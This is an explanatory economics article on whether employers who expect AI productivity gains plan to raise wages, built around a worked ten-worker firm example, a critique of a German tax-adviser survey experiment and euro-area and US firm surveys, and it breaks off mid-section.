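# Wage expectations when firms anticipate productivity gains from AI

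## How a productivity gain can reach pay

Wage expectations are the pay rises that employers expect to give their own staff, usually over the next one to three years. Economists and central banks collect them by survey. Every month the Bank of England asks about 2,500 British executives how wages at their firm have changed over the past year and how they expect them to change over the next. Since 2025 it has also asked them about artificial intelligence (AI). *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) pooled the British answers with those from the United States, Germany and Australia, covering nearly 6,000 executives in all. On average, these executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over three years.

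Employers who expect AI to make their firms more productive might also expect to raise pay, but on the evidence so far, few expect to raise it by nearly as much. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) showed German tax advisers expert estimates of how much of their work software could do. This raised the advisers' forecasts of revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points, profit growth by 2.6 and wage growth by only 0.3. Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers mean to keep the gains. They may be right, but that depends on how much a productivity gain should raise expected pay, and economic theory gives no single answer. Much depends on whether other employers gain too, and on what the firm's workers could earn if they left.

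### The terms

A firm's value added is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. Eurostat's *Gross value added* (2021) defines the term for whole economies as output minus intermediate consumption. Under the European Union's accounting rules, which *Value added, gross* from the Polish statistical office (GUS) reproduces, value added also equals the sum of employees' pay, wear on fixed capital, operating surplus, and taxes on production less subsidies. Leaving taxes aside, every euro of value added ends up as wages, capital costs or profit, so any gain that workers do not receive must go to capital costs or profit.

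Labour productivity is output or value added per worker or per hour. The OECD uses value added per hour worked. Surveys of firms often use a cruder measure. Yotzov and colleagues, for example, asked about sales per employee, which executives have to hand. This substitute works as long as bought-in materials and services stay a constant share of revenue. If a firm contracts out its payroll work and lets two clerks go, sales per employee rises even though each remaining employee may add no more value than before.

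The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers. *Productivity and Costs* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) puts it at 53.0 percent in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947. AI may not be the main cause. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains to date came too early for AI to have contributed much, as *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports. Pay can also rise while the labour share falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) estimates that the decline of the labour share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced workers' share of value added also increased the total.

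Nominal wages are pay in money, and real wages are pay measured by what it buys. American hourly compensation rose 4.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but only 1.0 percent after adjusting for consumer prices. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent over the same period. If an employer forecasts a 3 percent pay rise, that would leave its staff's real wages unchanged if prices also rose 3 percent.

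In economics, rent is what a firm and its workers earn together beyond what each could get elsewhere. The workers' alternative is their outside option, which is what they could earn or receive if they left the firm. The owners' alternative is the return their capital would bring in another use. A firm with loyal clients and staff who know those clients' affairs earns rent, because neither the firm nor its staff could do as well without the other. Rent sharing is the part of the rent that workers receive as higher pay.

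Pass-through is how much pay changes when a firm's productivity or profit changes. Writers use the term in two senses. It can mean an elasticity, which is the percentage change in pay for each 1% change in productivity, or a share, which is the number of cents workers receive out of each extra euro. The two numbers can differ greatly for the same pay rise.

### A firm with ten workers

In a hypothetical firm with 10 workers, each worker produces value added of 100,000 euros a year and earns 50,000. Capital costs, which here include the ordinary return the owners could get on their money elsewhere, are 30,000 per worker. That leaves a profit of 20,000 per worker, or 200,000 for the firm.

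Now suppose that AI raises productivity by 2 percent, so that value added per worker goes to 102,000. This is not a small gain. American executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected 2.25 percent over three years, and the OECD puts productivity growth in its median member country at 0.4 percent for 2024. Suppose also that capital costs do not change. That is a fair approximation of how most firms have adopted AI so far: Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 734 corporate executives, found that adoption at most firms consists mainly of subscriptions, with little new capital per worker. (A subscription is a bought-in service, so the 2 percent here is the gain after paying for it.)

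The firm has 2,000 euros more per worker to divide. What happens to profit depends on how much of it goes into pay.

| Per worker, in euros | Value added | Wage | Capital costs | Profit | Change in profit | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 100,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | | 50.0% |
| Pay unchanged | 102,000 | 50,000 | 30,000 | 22,000 | +10% | 49.0% |
| Pay up 2 percent | 102,000 | 51,000 | 30,000 | 21,000 | +5% | 50.0% |
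| Pay up 4 percent | 102,000 | 52,000 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 0% | 51.0% |

If wages stay the same, profit rises 10 percent. If wages rise 2 percent, in step with productivity, the worker receives half of the new money and the same share of value added as before, but profit still rises 5 percent. Profit grows faster than pay because it starts smaller and capital costs have not grown. The owners and the worker each gain 1,000 euros, which is 5 percent of a 20,000 euro profit but 2 percent of a 50,000 euro wage. For pay and profit to grow at the same rate, both would have to rise by about 2.9 percent, so pay would have to grow faster than productivity.

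The result depends on capital costs staying fixed. If they had also risen 2 percent, to 30,600, a 2 percent pay rise would have left 20,400 for the owners, and profit would also have grown by exactly 2 percent.

When firms in a survey forecast faster growth in profit than in wages, some of the gap is arithmetic and would appear even at a firm that passed on productivity gains in full. Comparing wage growth with growth in value added per worker is safer, and comparing the two increases in euros is safer still.

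The example also separates the two senses of pass-through. If the firm raises pay by 1 percent, or 500 euros, the elasticity is 0.5, because pay rises half as fast as productivity. The share is 25 percent, because workers receive 500 of the 2,000 euros. In general the share equals the elasticity times the labour share, so at this firm it is always half the elasticity.

### One firm's gain and everyone's gain

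The simplest theory of wages predicts that the ten workers get none of the gain. *Firms and Labor Market Inequality* (Card, Cardoso and colleagues, 2016) describes the standard competitive model, in which firms take market wages as given, and differences between firms affect who gets hired but not what any particular worker earns. If people with the right skills can all earn 50,000 at other firms, the firm can hire as many as it wants at 50,000 and has no reason to offer 51,000 just because its software has improved. If it offered 49,000, its staff would leave.

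What the firm does in this model is grow. An employer goes on hiring as long as the marginal product of labour, the extra output that one more worker would bring, is worth more than the wage. If AI raises that marginal product, an eleventh worker becomes worth having, perhaps a twelfth, until the next recruit would add only 50,000 again. The firm ends up larger and more profitable, with pay where it was. (Average output per worker can rise without the marginal product rising, particularly when the software does the added work itself, and then the firm has no reason even to hire.)

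If instead the marginal product of labour rises 2 percent at every firm, each firm wants to hire an eleventh worker at 50,000, but there are no spare workers. Although each firm would still prefer to pay 50,000, they bid against each other until the wage reaches 51,000 and none wants to expand further.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) derives a formal version of this in a model with three kinds of labour, where people make the AI. The wage of workers who have no part in making AI moves one-for-one with GDP. The wages of workers whom AI producers also hire follow a different path, because AI draws them from one sector to another. So even in a frictionless economy, a general gain need not raise everybody's pay equally. The OECD paper *Decoupling of wages from productivity* gives another reason for caution about the 51,000 figure. It found that over two decades productivity in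 most member countries had grown without a matching rise in the typical worker's real pay.

Real labour markets lie somewhere between the two cases. Carlsson, Messina and Nordström Skans (2011), in *Wage Adjustment and Productivity Shocks*, tested the difference in Swedish manufacturing. They used each firm's prices to separate productivity gains from price increases, and followed the same workers at the same firms over time. Wages responded almost three times as strongly to sector-wide productivity gains as to gains at a single firm. They tentatively estimate that workers' outside options explain about half of the difference, and conjecture that the rest reflects Swedish wage bargaining, much of which takes place above the level of the firm.

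Wages rose less in response to a single firm's gain, but they did rise, contrary to the competitive model. Card and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and concluded that a 10 percent rise in value added per worker typically raises wages by 0.5 to 1.5 percent, after allowing for better firms hiring better workers. At the firm with ten workers, a 2 percent gain would then raise each worker's annual pay by 50 to 150 euros, out of a gain of 2,000 euros per worker.

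It can therefore make sense for a single firm to expect flat wages. A manager who expects to get ahead of competitors and keep hiring at the going rate should forecast higher profit and roughly unchanged pay. That forecast is harder to defend when thousands of managers make it at once about software that all of them can subscribe to. If they are right about the gain, and it makes workers more worth hiring, they will bid against each other for the same people. Perhaps they expect this to happen only after the three years that surveys usually cover, or think AI will do the work they would otherwise have hired people to do. Many may not have considered what their rivals will pay. Managers' answers about their own payrolls are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Yotzov and colleagues note that they did not ask executives to forecast the wider employment effects of higher profits,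 higher real wages or lower prices.

### Channels and obstacles

The most direct way a productivity gain can reach workers is through a larger share of the firm's own rent, which they may win by bargaining or which the employer may concede to keep them. A firm that pays the legal minimum can escape this pressure. In *When do employers share?*, Bassier and Budlender (2025) found that South African firms paying the minimum continued to do so when their revenue productivity rose, and kept the gain.

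Competition for staff can raise pay by improving what workers could earn elsewhere. *Labor Market Monopsony* (Kline, 2025) reviews the theory of employers' wage-setting power, which starts from these outside options. Competition does not raise pay this way if rival employers have not become more productive, or if AI has reduced their need for these workers.

Lower prices raise real wages even if nominal pay stays the same. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how this can happen. Each firm automates to take customers from its rivals, but because they all do it, their advantages cancel out and prices fall. Weak competition between sellers can keep prices from falling, and so can regulation. In German tax advice, for example, a government schedule fixes the fees for many standard services.

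### Why forecasts matter before the gain arrives

For most firms, the productivity gain from AI is still a forecast. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89 percent of executives said that AI had made no difference to sales per employee over the past three years. Managers and workers cannot wait for results, because a firm has to set next year's pay budget this year, based on the revenue it expects.

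If the firm with ten workers budgets a 2 percent pay rise and the 2 percent productivity gain fails to appear, profit per worker falls 5 percent, from 20,000 to 19,000, and the pay rise is hard to take back. If it budgets no rise and the gain does appear, profit rises 10 percent and the workers must wait for the next pay round. A cautious employer who is unsure whether AI will deliver the gain will therefore leave pay unchanged.

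Brüll and colleagues point out that employers' beliefs shape both how much labour they want and which technology they adopt. In their data, the firms that planned to adopt AI tools were already looking for them. A belief about AI can therefore change what a firm's workers do, and what their labour is worth, well before anyone can measure a productivity gain. Expectations also affect wage claims, because staff who think AI will make their employer richer can ask for part of the money in advance, while staff who have heard nothing of it will probably settle for the usual rise.

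## The experiment with German tax advisers

Brüll and colleagues ran an information experiment with German tax advisers. In this type of experiment, researchers show a fact to randomly chosen respondents and compare their later answers with those of respondents who did not see it.

Tax advice suits a study of AI and pay because much of it is repetitive work with words and numbers, and German statistics cover its occupations separately. Tax clerks keep clients' books, run their payrolls and file their VAT returns. Certified tax assistants are clerks with a further qualification. Tax advisers hold the licence legally required for many filings, and auditors examine company accounts.

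### Who answered

Between November 2024 and April 2025 the researchers emailed everyone on Germany's official register of tax advisers, at more than 80,000 addresses. Registration is compulsory, so the list covers the whole profession. After removing retirees, professors, the tax departments of large companies and a few absurd answers, they had 1,736 respondents, about 2 percent of the addresses. The average respondent was 51, and three-quarters were self-employed. The median practice had nine employees and revenue of about 1 million euros. More than two-thirds of respondents in practices with up to three employees never used generative AI, compared with 39 percent in practices with more than eleven.

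The sample roughly matches the profession by sex, age and federal state. Because the response rate was low, the sample may still overrepresent advisers interested in AI, although those who replied at once gave similar results to those who needed a reminder. All participants first watched a short video in which the president of the Federal Chamber of Tax Advisers remarked that ChatGPT had narrowly passed a tax clerk's exam, so even the control group had just heard about AI.

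### What the advisers saw

Each adviser first estimated what percentage of the core tasks in each of the four occupations software could do in 2024. The researchers then drew on the Job-Futuromat, an online tool from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. Its score for an occupation is the share of core tasks that a computer could perform fully automatically with existing technology. The scores are 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 for certified tax assistants, 62 for tax advisers and 57 for auditors. Every core task counts the same, however many hours it takes. The score measures what is technically possible and does not predict job losses.

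For clerks, 99.3 percent of the advisers had guessed below the official figure, but this means little because guesses could not go above 100, which left almost no room to guess higher. For auditors, there was plenty of room to guess higher, and 89.1 percent had still guessed below the official figure.

The survey randomly assigned each adviser to one of four groups with equal probability. Every group saw a chart of its own estimates. The control group saw nothing else, while a second group also saw the official scores for clerks and assistants, a third saw those for advisers and auditors, and the fourth saw all four scores. Everyone could then revise their estimates on the next screen. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2024) registered this design in *Automation and White Collar Employers* before the survey began and listed pay plans among the main outcomes, so they did not choose to highlight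 pay after seeing a striking result.

Control group estimates barely changed. Among advisers who saw all four scores, the average estimate rose by 13.1 percentage points for clerks, 12.2 for assistants, 9.1 for advisers and 9.3 for auditors. Advisers whose first estimates were lowest raised them the most. According to the fitted equation, an adviser who first estimated 20 percent for clerks gave a final estimate about 15 points higher than a control respondent with the same first estimate. For a first estimate of 80 percent, the difference was about 7.5 points.

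Both are well below 100. The advisers gave the official score some weight but gave their own opinion more. Advisers who saw only the scores for advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for clerks. With a first guess of 50 percent, they raised it by about 12 points, compared with 3 points for advisers who were told that clerks were 100 percent automatable. Perhaps a score of 100 percent seemed absurd to people who employ clerks, while 62 percent for their own job was believable and made them reconsider the jobs below theirs.

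### From beliefs to forecasts

Comparing advisers who think clerks' work is highly automatable with advisers who do not would be misleading, because someone who is keen on technology may rate the software highly and also expect high revenue, without the one causing the other. The method of instrumental variables avoids this problem by using only the part of a belief that comes from an outside source, here the random draw. In its simplest form, it divides the difference in average forecasts between the informed group and the control group by the difference in their average beliefs. If the scores raised beliefs by 10 points and revenue forecasts by 1 point, the estimate would be that each one-point increase in belief raises the revenue forecast by a tenth of a point.

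Brüll and colleagues had four beliefs and three informed groups, so they worked in two stages. In the first, they predicted each adviser's revised beliefs from the group the adviser was in and the original guesses. In the second, they related the forecasts for revenue, profit, pay and so on to the predicted beliefs, which gave one coefficient for each occupation. The four beliefs moved together, so a coefficient on its own means little. They therefore multiplied each one by the average belief change for its occupation (the 13.1, 12.2, 9.1 and 9.3 points) and added up the results:

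effect = (coefficient for clerks × 13.1) + (assistants × 12.2) + (advisers × 9.1) + (auditors × 9.3)

The sum estimates how much forecasts change when an adviser's beliefs move by the average amount that the four scores moved them. Many experimenters instead scale effects by the standard deviation of beliefs. Here it is about twice that average, so using it would have roughly doubled every effect but left the ratios between effects about the same.

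| Forecast | What the question covered | Control group average | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Change through AI, no period stated | 12.19% | +1.6 |
| Profit | Change through AI, no period stated | 10.35% | +2.6 |
| Costs | Change through AI, no period stated | 1.74% | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Average hourly wage | Change over the next 12 months, for any reason | 6.28% | +0.3 |
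| New staff | Hires from 2025 to 2027, as a share of staff | 13.58% | No clear change |
| Dismissals | Staff to dismiss if automation could replace tasks, as a share of staff | 23.05% | No clear change |

The 23 percent dismissal figure comes from a hypothetical question about what advisers would do if automation could take over tasks. It looks alarming for a trade that can hardly find clerks, but it does not show what the advisers plan to do.

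The advisers expected the gain to come mostly from the clerks' work. Their forecasts of revenue per working hour rose by 7.3 points for clerks, 5.8 for assistants, 3.6 for advisers and 4.1 for auditors. Forecasts were already highest for clerks, at about 27 percent against 14 for auditors, so the four increases are similar relative to those levels. These increases are hard to reconcile with the forecast for the practice as a whole. If every occupation brings in at least 3.6 percent more per hour and nobody works fewer hours, revenue must rise by at least 3.6 percent, yet the advisers raised their revenue forecast by only 1.6 points. They may have been guessing, or they may expect shorter hours or fewer staff as people retire, which the question on dismissals does not cover.

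To check the hiring answers, Brüll and colleagues matched respondents to vacancies on the Federal Employment Agency's job portal between April and August 2025. The estimated effect on the share of practices posting a vacancy was 0.15 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to +0.50. Their claim that this excludes even moderate effects is too strong, because only 1.3 percent of practices posted a vacancy, and half a point more would raise that share by more than a third. Still, the data contain no evidence that the advisers changed their recruitment.

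The subgroup results add little. Smaller practices planned an extra 0.32 points of pay, which is significant on its own but not significantly different from the figure for larger practices. Advisers above the median age planned an extra 0.41 points and younger ones almost nothing, a difference of borderline significance. Brüll and colleagues made eighteen comparisons (six outcomes, each split by age, size and AI use), and chance alone will usually produce about one such result among that many. Regular users of AI planned both fewer hires and fewer dismissals after the information, which may mean that they hope to grow without adding staff.

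### How much the random draw contributes

The estimated wage effect is small, at 0.3 points, but very precise, with a p-value of 0.004 that implies a standard error of about 0.10. The random draw cannot account for that precision. Planned pay rises in the control group had a standard deviation of 7.27 points, and 1,285 advisers answered the pay question, or roughly 320 in each group. The standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is about 0.57 points, so their average plans will often differ by half a point through chance alone. When Brüll and colleagues registered the experiment, they calculated that groups of 400 would allow them to detect an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which for pay is 1.5 points, about five times the effect they report.

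The additional precision must come from the opinions that advisers already held. In the first stage, an adviser's original guess predicts the revised belief far better than the group does, and the published second-stage tables include only the predicted beliefs, with no separate control for the original guess. An adviser who had always thought that software could do a clerk's job therefore counts as evidence in the same way as one who changed their mind because of the scores. Brüll and colleagues argue that no further control is necessary because an adviser's character affects the revised belief only through the original guess, but the second stage would have to hold that guess constant for this argument to work. Without that control, an optimist's high guess and high revenue forecast can still produce an apparent effect. Their estimates agree closely with those from a simpler regression,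 but that regression also relies on the original guesses.

The same applies to revenue and profit, where chance differences between two groups would be around 2.3 and 1.6 points. So the published effects combine the effect of the information with differences between advisers who believe in automation and those who do not, and those differences probably account for the larger part. This is less of a problem for the question of pay than it might seem. Advisers who think their staff's work is more automatable expect more revenue and profit from AI but plan to pay only slightly more, whether or not the scores on the screen caused this pattern.

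### Twelve months or three years

The figures of 1.6 and 0.3 do not measure growth over the same period. The pay question asked how the practice planned to change the average hourly wage of all employees over the next 12 months, for whatever reason. The question on revenue, profit and costs asked for the percentage change through the use of AI, without specifying a period. The three-year horizon that Brüll and colleagues mention applies to the questions about staff. The pay figure is therefore annual, while the revenue and profit figures are cumulative over whatever period each adviser had in mind. That period was probably several years, since the control group expected AI to add 12 percent to revenue when many practices had never used it.

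Dividing the effects gives about 0.19 points of pay for each point of revenue (0.3 / 1.6) and about 0.12 for each point of profit (0.3 / 2.6). If the 0.3 points are a single addition to pay, the revenue ratio stays at 0.19. If the advisers expected the revenue gain over three years and would add 0.3 points to each year's pay rise, pay would go up by 0.9 percent against 1.6 percent for revenue, a ratio of 0.56. Over five years, pay would go up by 1.5 percent, almost as much as revenue. The survey does not show which case applies.

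There are other reasons not to treat 0.19 as a pass-through rate. It is based on revenue rather than value added, and on forecasts rather than actual earnings. It also combines different groups of respondents, since 1,285 advisers answered the pay question and only 851 the revenue question. The pay question covered all employees together, so the answers can't be used to tell whether owners mean to pay clerks more than the rest, though they expect the clerks' hours to gain the most. The confidence interval for the wage effect runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 points, which alone would put the ratio between 0.06 and 0.31.

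If bought-in services stay a constant share of revenue, value added per worker at the firm with ten workers also rises by 1.6 percent, or 1,600 euros. A 0.3 percent pay rise is 150 euros, about 9 percent of that increase. The elasticity of pay with respect to value added per worker is therefore 0.19, slightly above the 0.05 to 0.15 that Card and colleagues found typical when a single firm becomes more productive, so by that standard the tax advisers are no less generous than other employers.

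The ratio of pay growth to profit growth needs a different benchmark. Even if pay at this firm grew as fast as productivity, profit would grow two and a half times as fast as pay, so the benchmark for the 0.12 ratio is 0.4.

### Do the owners mean to keep the gain?

Brüll and colleagues did not ask the advisers whether they would share a gain, or why not. They infer from two forecasts that the owners intend to keep it, but the forecasts are not consistent enough to support that inference.

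If the owners expected to keep nearly all of the gain, they should have expected much more profit. At the firm with ten workers, 1,600 euros of extra value added less 150 euros of extra pay leaves 1,450 euros, which raises profit by 7 percent. The advisers raised their profit forecasts by only 2.6 percentage points. With revenue up 1.6 percent and costs flat, profit would grow by 2.6 percent only if it made up about 60 percent of revenue. That seems high for a practice with nine employees, even though a self-employed adviser's profit includes the pay for the adviser's own work. The control group's averages are even odder, with revenue up 12 percent, costs up 2 percent and profit up only 10 percent. At any single profitable firm with that revenue and cost growth, profit would grow faster than revenue.

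The advisers may not have done the sums, or they may expect higher costs to absorb part of the gain. The estimated effect on costs is −0.6 points, but its confidence interval extends to about +1.1. At the firm with ten workers, where wages and capital cost 80,000 euros per worker, a 1.1 percent rise in costs would take 880 of the 1,600 euros and leave profit growth of 3.6 percent, close to what the advisers forecast. After seeing the scores, more advisers planned changes that could involve such spending. The share planning to train their staff rose by about 5 points from 76 percent, and the share planning to adopt AI tools rose by 9.4 points from 71 percent. Training costs the owner money and may later raise what a clerk can earn, but a question about hourly wages does not capture it.

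The control group was already planning a large pay rise, of 6.28 percent within a year. During the survey, the finance ministry submitted the *Fünfte Verordnung zur Änderung der Steuerberatervergütungsverordnung* (2025) to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states. In it, the ministry estimated that collectively agreed monthly pay in professional, scientific and technical services had risen by a little over 6.6 percent between mid-2020 and early 2024. The advisers were thus planning to raise pay almost as much in one year as those agreements had in nearly four. Some of the planned increase was surely catching up with inflation, and some may already have reflected hopes for AI. An owner who has just decided on 6 percent has less reason to raise it further after learning that the software is better than expected.

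The best support for Brüll and colleagues' interpretation is an earlier study they cite, by Rostam-Afschar and Strohmaier, of German architects and engineers, whose fees the state also sets. An unexpected 10 percent increase in those fees raised the employers' own net income by 8 percent but had no effect on their employees' wages, even though the money had already arrived. However, a fee increase only brings in more money, whereas software also changes how much a clerk can do and how much the practice needs clerks.

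### Fees that the law sets

German law regulates the fees for most of a tax adviser's work. The adviser looks up the "full fee" for the value of the matter in a table and charges a fraction of it, within a range set for each kind of work. *Beispiele zur Berechnung einer konkreten Gebühr nach der Steuerberatervergütungsverordnung* (2020), from the regional chamber Steuerberaterkammer Stuttgart, gives the example of an employee who earns 20,000 euros a year and wants an allowance entered for wage tax. The adviser could charge between one and four twentieths of the full fee, or 37.95 to 151.80 euros at the rates of the time.

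The fee does not depend on the hours worked, so if software halves the time that such an application takes, revenue per hour doubles, provided that the practice has other clients to fill the time. Brüll and colleagues therefore think that the extra revenue must come from clerks serving more clients, not from higher prices. For some tasks, the schedule sets the fee by time instead, so faster work means a smaller bill.

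The fee schedule also does not fall when the work gets cheaper. In its 2025 amendment, the finance ministry raised the value-based fees by 6 percent and the middle of the range for payroll work by about 9 percent, citing higher staff and material costs. According to the Bundesrat document, such increases are usually measured against general income growth. Fees therefore follow pay across the economy, and productivity gains in tax advice stay within the practices until the ministry decides otherwise.

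German tax advisers' fees are not completely fixed. The fee ranges are wide, and the amended rules let an adviser and client agree on a lower fee for work outside court proceedings, as long as it is reasonably proportionate to the work, the responsibility and the liability risk. A practice with cheap software can therefore charge less than its competitors. The law also limits competition in other ways, since companies must use a licensed adviser, not a chatbot, for certain filings.

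This limit does not apply to most of the economy. Where firms set their own prices and can all buy the same software, competition will make them pass part of the gain to customers, so their managers should forecast smaller increases in revenue and profit than the tax advisers did. The gap between profit and pay would then be narrower, even though staff would be paid no more. The finding is more likely to apply to architects, engineers and other professions whose fees the state sets.

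### Pay scales and scarce clerks

Brüll and colleagues also mention that most tax occupations have fixed pay scales, with some room for informal rewards. If a scale decides what a clerk earns, an owner's view of AI will hardly change next year's wage. But the scales cannot bind very tightly, because planned pay rises in the control group averaged 6.28 percent with a standard deviation of 7.27 points, and owners following a common scale would have given much closer answers. To the extent that scales do slow changes in pay, collective agreements that set wages a year or two ahead, as in much of German industry, will do the same. The effect will be much weaker where managers negotiate with each employee.

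The labour market for tax clerks ought to have had the opposite effect. In 2023 there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk, and about 2 for every unemployed tax adviser. In *Fachkräfteengpassanalyse 2024*, the Federal Employment Agency's yearly analysis of skill shortages, Klaus, Beckmann and Deyerler (2025) rated skilled tax occupations, with 119,207 employees, at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2.0 or higher counts as a shortage. These occupations received top marks for unemployment and vacancy duration, which require an unemployment rate below 3 percent and vacancies that typically stay open for at least 80 days.

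An employer who is short of clerks and expects each one to bring in more revenue has good reason to pay more to keep them. Brüll and colleagues make this point and interpret the absence of a large wage effect as a sign that owners expect the gain but do not plan to share it. The planned 6 percent raise suggests that scarcity was already pushing up pay, whatever the advisers thought of AI. The scores may also have reduced the fear of scarcity. An owner who learns that software could do all of a clerk's tasks may expect more revenue per clerk but worry less about losing one. The experiment cannot separate these two reactions because the same score can cause both.

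Few other workers are so hard to replace. In 2025, qualified unemployed people outnumbered vacancies in Germany for the first time since the pandemic, at nearly 1.25 million to just over 1.1 million, according to KOFA, a German centre for research on skilled labour. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Informationen der BA-Statistik für kommunale Träger* (2026) lists 157 shortage occupations in 2025, down from 163 in 2024. If owners add only 0.3 points for staff they can barely replace, employers with many applicants will hardly add more.

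### Owners and their plans

Most of the respondents own their practice, so the profit they forecast is their own income. The owner of a nine-person practice can quickly decide whether to give everyone a raise. In a large company, the person who answers a survey rarely sets the pay budget and does not keep the remaining profit, so such managers' answers may differ in either direction. The sample provides little evidence about them, with only 148 observations from practices that had more than 150 employees or 10 million euros in revenue. The quarter of respondents who are employees may not know what the owner intends.

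Finally, respondents reported planned raises, which may differ from what they later paid. Brüll and colleagues checked the reported revenue and staff numbers against company accounts where they could and found good agreement. They also checked hiring against real vacancies. They have no such check on pay, which would require payroll records from the same practices. This limit applies to every survey that asks employers about future wages, and it matters more where staff are scarce. An adviser who planned a 6 percent raise in January 2025 may have given 4 percent by the end of the year, or 9 percent to a clerk with an offer from another practice.

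## What other surveys of firms and workers find

Tax advisers are a small profession with regulated fees, so their answers may not apply to other employers. Central banks have asked executives in most industries about AI, but mainly about its effects on jobs, sales and investment. They have less evidence on pay, and it is often indirect.

### Heavy users of AI in the euro area

The European Central Bank and the European Commission run the Survey on the Access to Finance of Enterprises (SAFE). In December 2025 they asked around 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries how much they used AI. About 30 percent did not use it, and 7 percent called their use significant. The firms also forecast how much their wages, selling prices and headcount would change over the next 12 months. The wage question does not mention AI, so economists can look for a link only by comparing the wage forecasts of firms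 that do and do not use AI.

Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) report in *Adopting and investing in AI*, an article in the ECB's *Economic Bulletin*, that firms making significant use of AI expected to raise wages by 3.7 percent on average, compared with 3.1 percent for firms that did not use it. Significant users might be more common in countries or industries where wages were rising faster, but the gap was still 0.6 percentage points in a regression that controls for industry, country and firm size. The same controls reduced the gap in expected employment growth from 2.2 points to 1.3, so they explained part of the difference in hiring plans but none of the difference in expected wage growth.

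Ferrando and colleagues reran the regression in a longer paper on the same survey round, *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, this time controlling for more firm characteristics. They found no significant difference in expected wages between AI users and non-users. In the regressions for turnover and employment, they added the firm's turnover and fixed investment over the previous three months, and they presumably did the same for wages.

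Firms that have just had a good quarter tend to expect another, whether or not they use AI. When the regression accounts for this, the differences between heavy AI users and non-users shrink. Heavy users were 21 points more likely than non-users to expect higher turnover before the adjustment, and 17 points more likely after it. The difference for fixed investment fell from 13 points to 9, and the difference in expected employment growth fell from 1.3 points to 1.1.

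If the wage gap shrank by similar proportions, it would now be between 0.4 and 0.5 points, which could easily fail a significance test. Seven percent of 6,000 firms is about 420. If their wage plans varied as widely as those of the tax advisers, the gap between heavy users and non-users would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, and even the original 0.6-point gap could be due to chance. The later survey is therefore too imprecise to show whether the gap has disappeared.

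If AI caused the extra turnover, the first regression comes closer to AI's effect on pay, because controlling for turnover removes part of that effect. If the firms were growing anyway, the second comes closer. The second case seems more likely, because there is little sign yet that AI has changed what most firms earn per worker. Ferrando and colleagues found that AI users were no more likely than other firms to report turnover growing faster than staff, except in information, communications and research.

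The size of the gap also suggests that AI did not cause all of it. The German executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9 percent over three years, or 0.3 percent a year. If an employer with that forecast added 0.6 points to the yearly pay rise because of AI, the extra pay would be twice the expected productivity gain. Heavy users may expect much larger gains than the average firm. At a firm that expects 2.5 percent a year, an extra 0.6 points of pay would imply an elasticity of 0.24, which is high compared with the studies that Card and colleagues reviewed but not absurd.

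The clearest difference in the longer paper is that heavy users expected their selling prices to rise 0.85 points more than non-users did, while their forecasts for input costs were about the same. At the firm with ten workers, prices 0.85 percent higher would add at least 850 euros of value added per worker without any extra output. If pay also rose by the 0.6 points in the *Bulletin* article, each worker would receive 300 euros of that. If pay did not change, the owners would keep it all. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that heavy users may be passing on the cost of AI, selling something better, or gaining a stronger market position. Busy firms can also charge more, whether or not they use AI. These firms do not expect to cut prices, so cheaper goods from them are unlikely to raise their customers' real wages for at least the next year.

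### Which firms adopt AI

In the British data, Yotzov and colleagues found that larger, more productive and higher-paying firms were more likely to use AI. According to their fitted line, a firm whose average wage is twice another's is about 9 percentage points more likely to use it. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use it, even after allowing for size, pay and industry.

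High pay alone would not produce the gap in SAFE, which concerns pay growth, because a firm that pays well can still give the same 3 percent raise as other firms. The difference in how fast firms grow is more important. Significant use of AI is twice as common among euro area firms less than five years old as among established firms, and young firms that survive often expand quickly. The regression in the *Bulletin* article controls for firm size but not age.

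Suppose the firm with ten workers wins several new clients and plans to raise pay by 3.7 percent to hire two more people. It also buys AI software, because it has money to spend and too much work. A similar firm with no new clients buys no software and plans a 3.1 percent raise. Comparing the two would attribute the difference of 0.6 percentage points to the software, although the first firm would have raised pay by 3.7 percent without it.

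The bias can also be downward. Firms that struggle to pay their staff may buy AI to save on labour, and their low wage forecasts would then make AI appear to lower pay. In SAFE, firms most often said they adopted AI to improve business processes, and fewer mentioned personnel costs, so this bias probably matters less than the one from growth.

An experiment avoids the problem, because the random draw puts fast-growing firms in one group as often as in the other. Its result can therefore differ from a comparison of users with non-users even if both are correct calculations. They also answer different questions. The German experiment changed what tax advisers believed about software that many of them had never used, while the heavy users in SAFE already had AI in their daily work. (The tax advisers' extra 0.3 points of pay also rest partly on differences between advisers that existed before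 the experiment, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks.)

### Asking executives about AI and labour costs

Another way to avoid comparing different firms is to ask executives how AI affects their own. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American financial executives this way between November 2025 and January 2026. The core of the sample came from the CFO Survey, a panel of chief financial officers run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta. The median firm had 118 employees.

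The questionnaire in the March 2026 version of Baslandze and colleagues' paper asked respondents how AI had affected each of a list of outcomes over the past 12 months and how it would affect each over the next 12. The list included labour costs per worker, so of the surveys discussed here, this one comes closest to asking employers what AI will do to pay.

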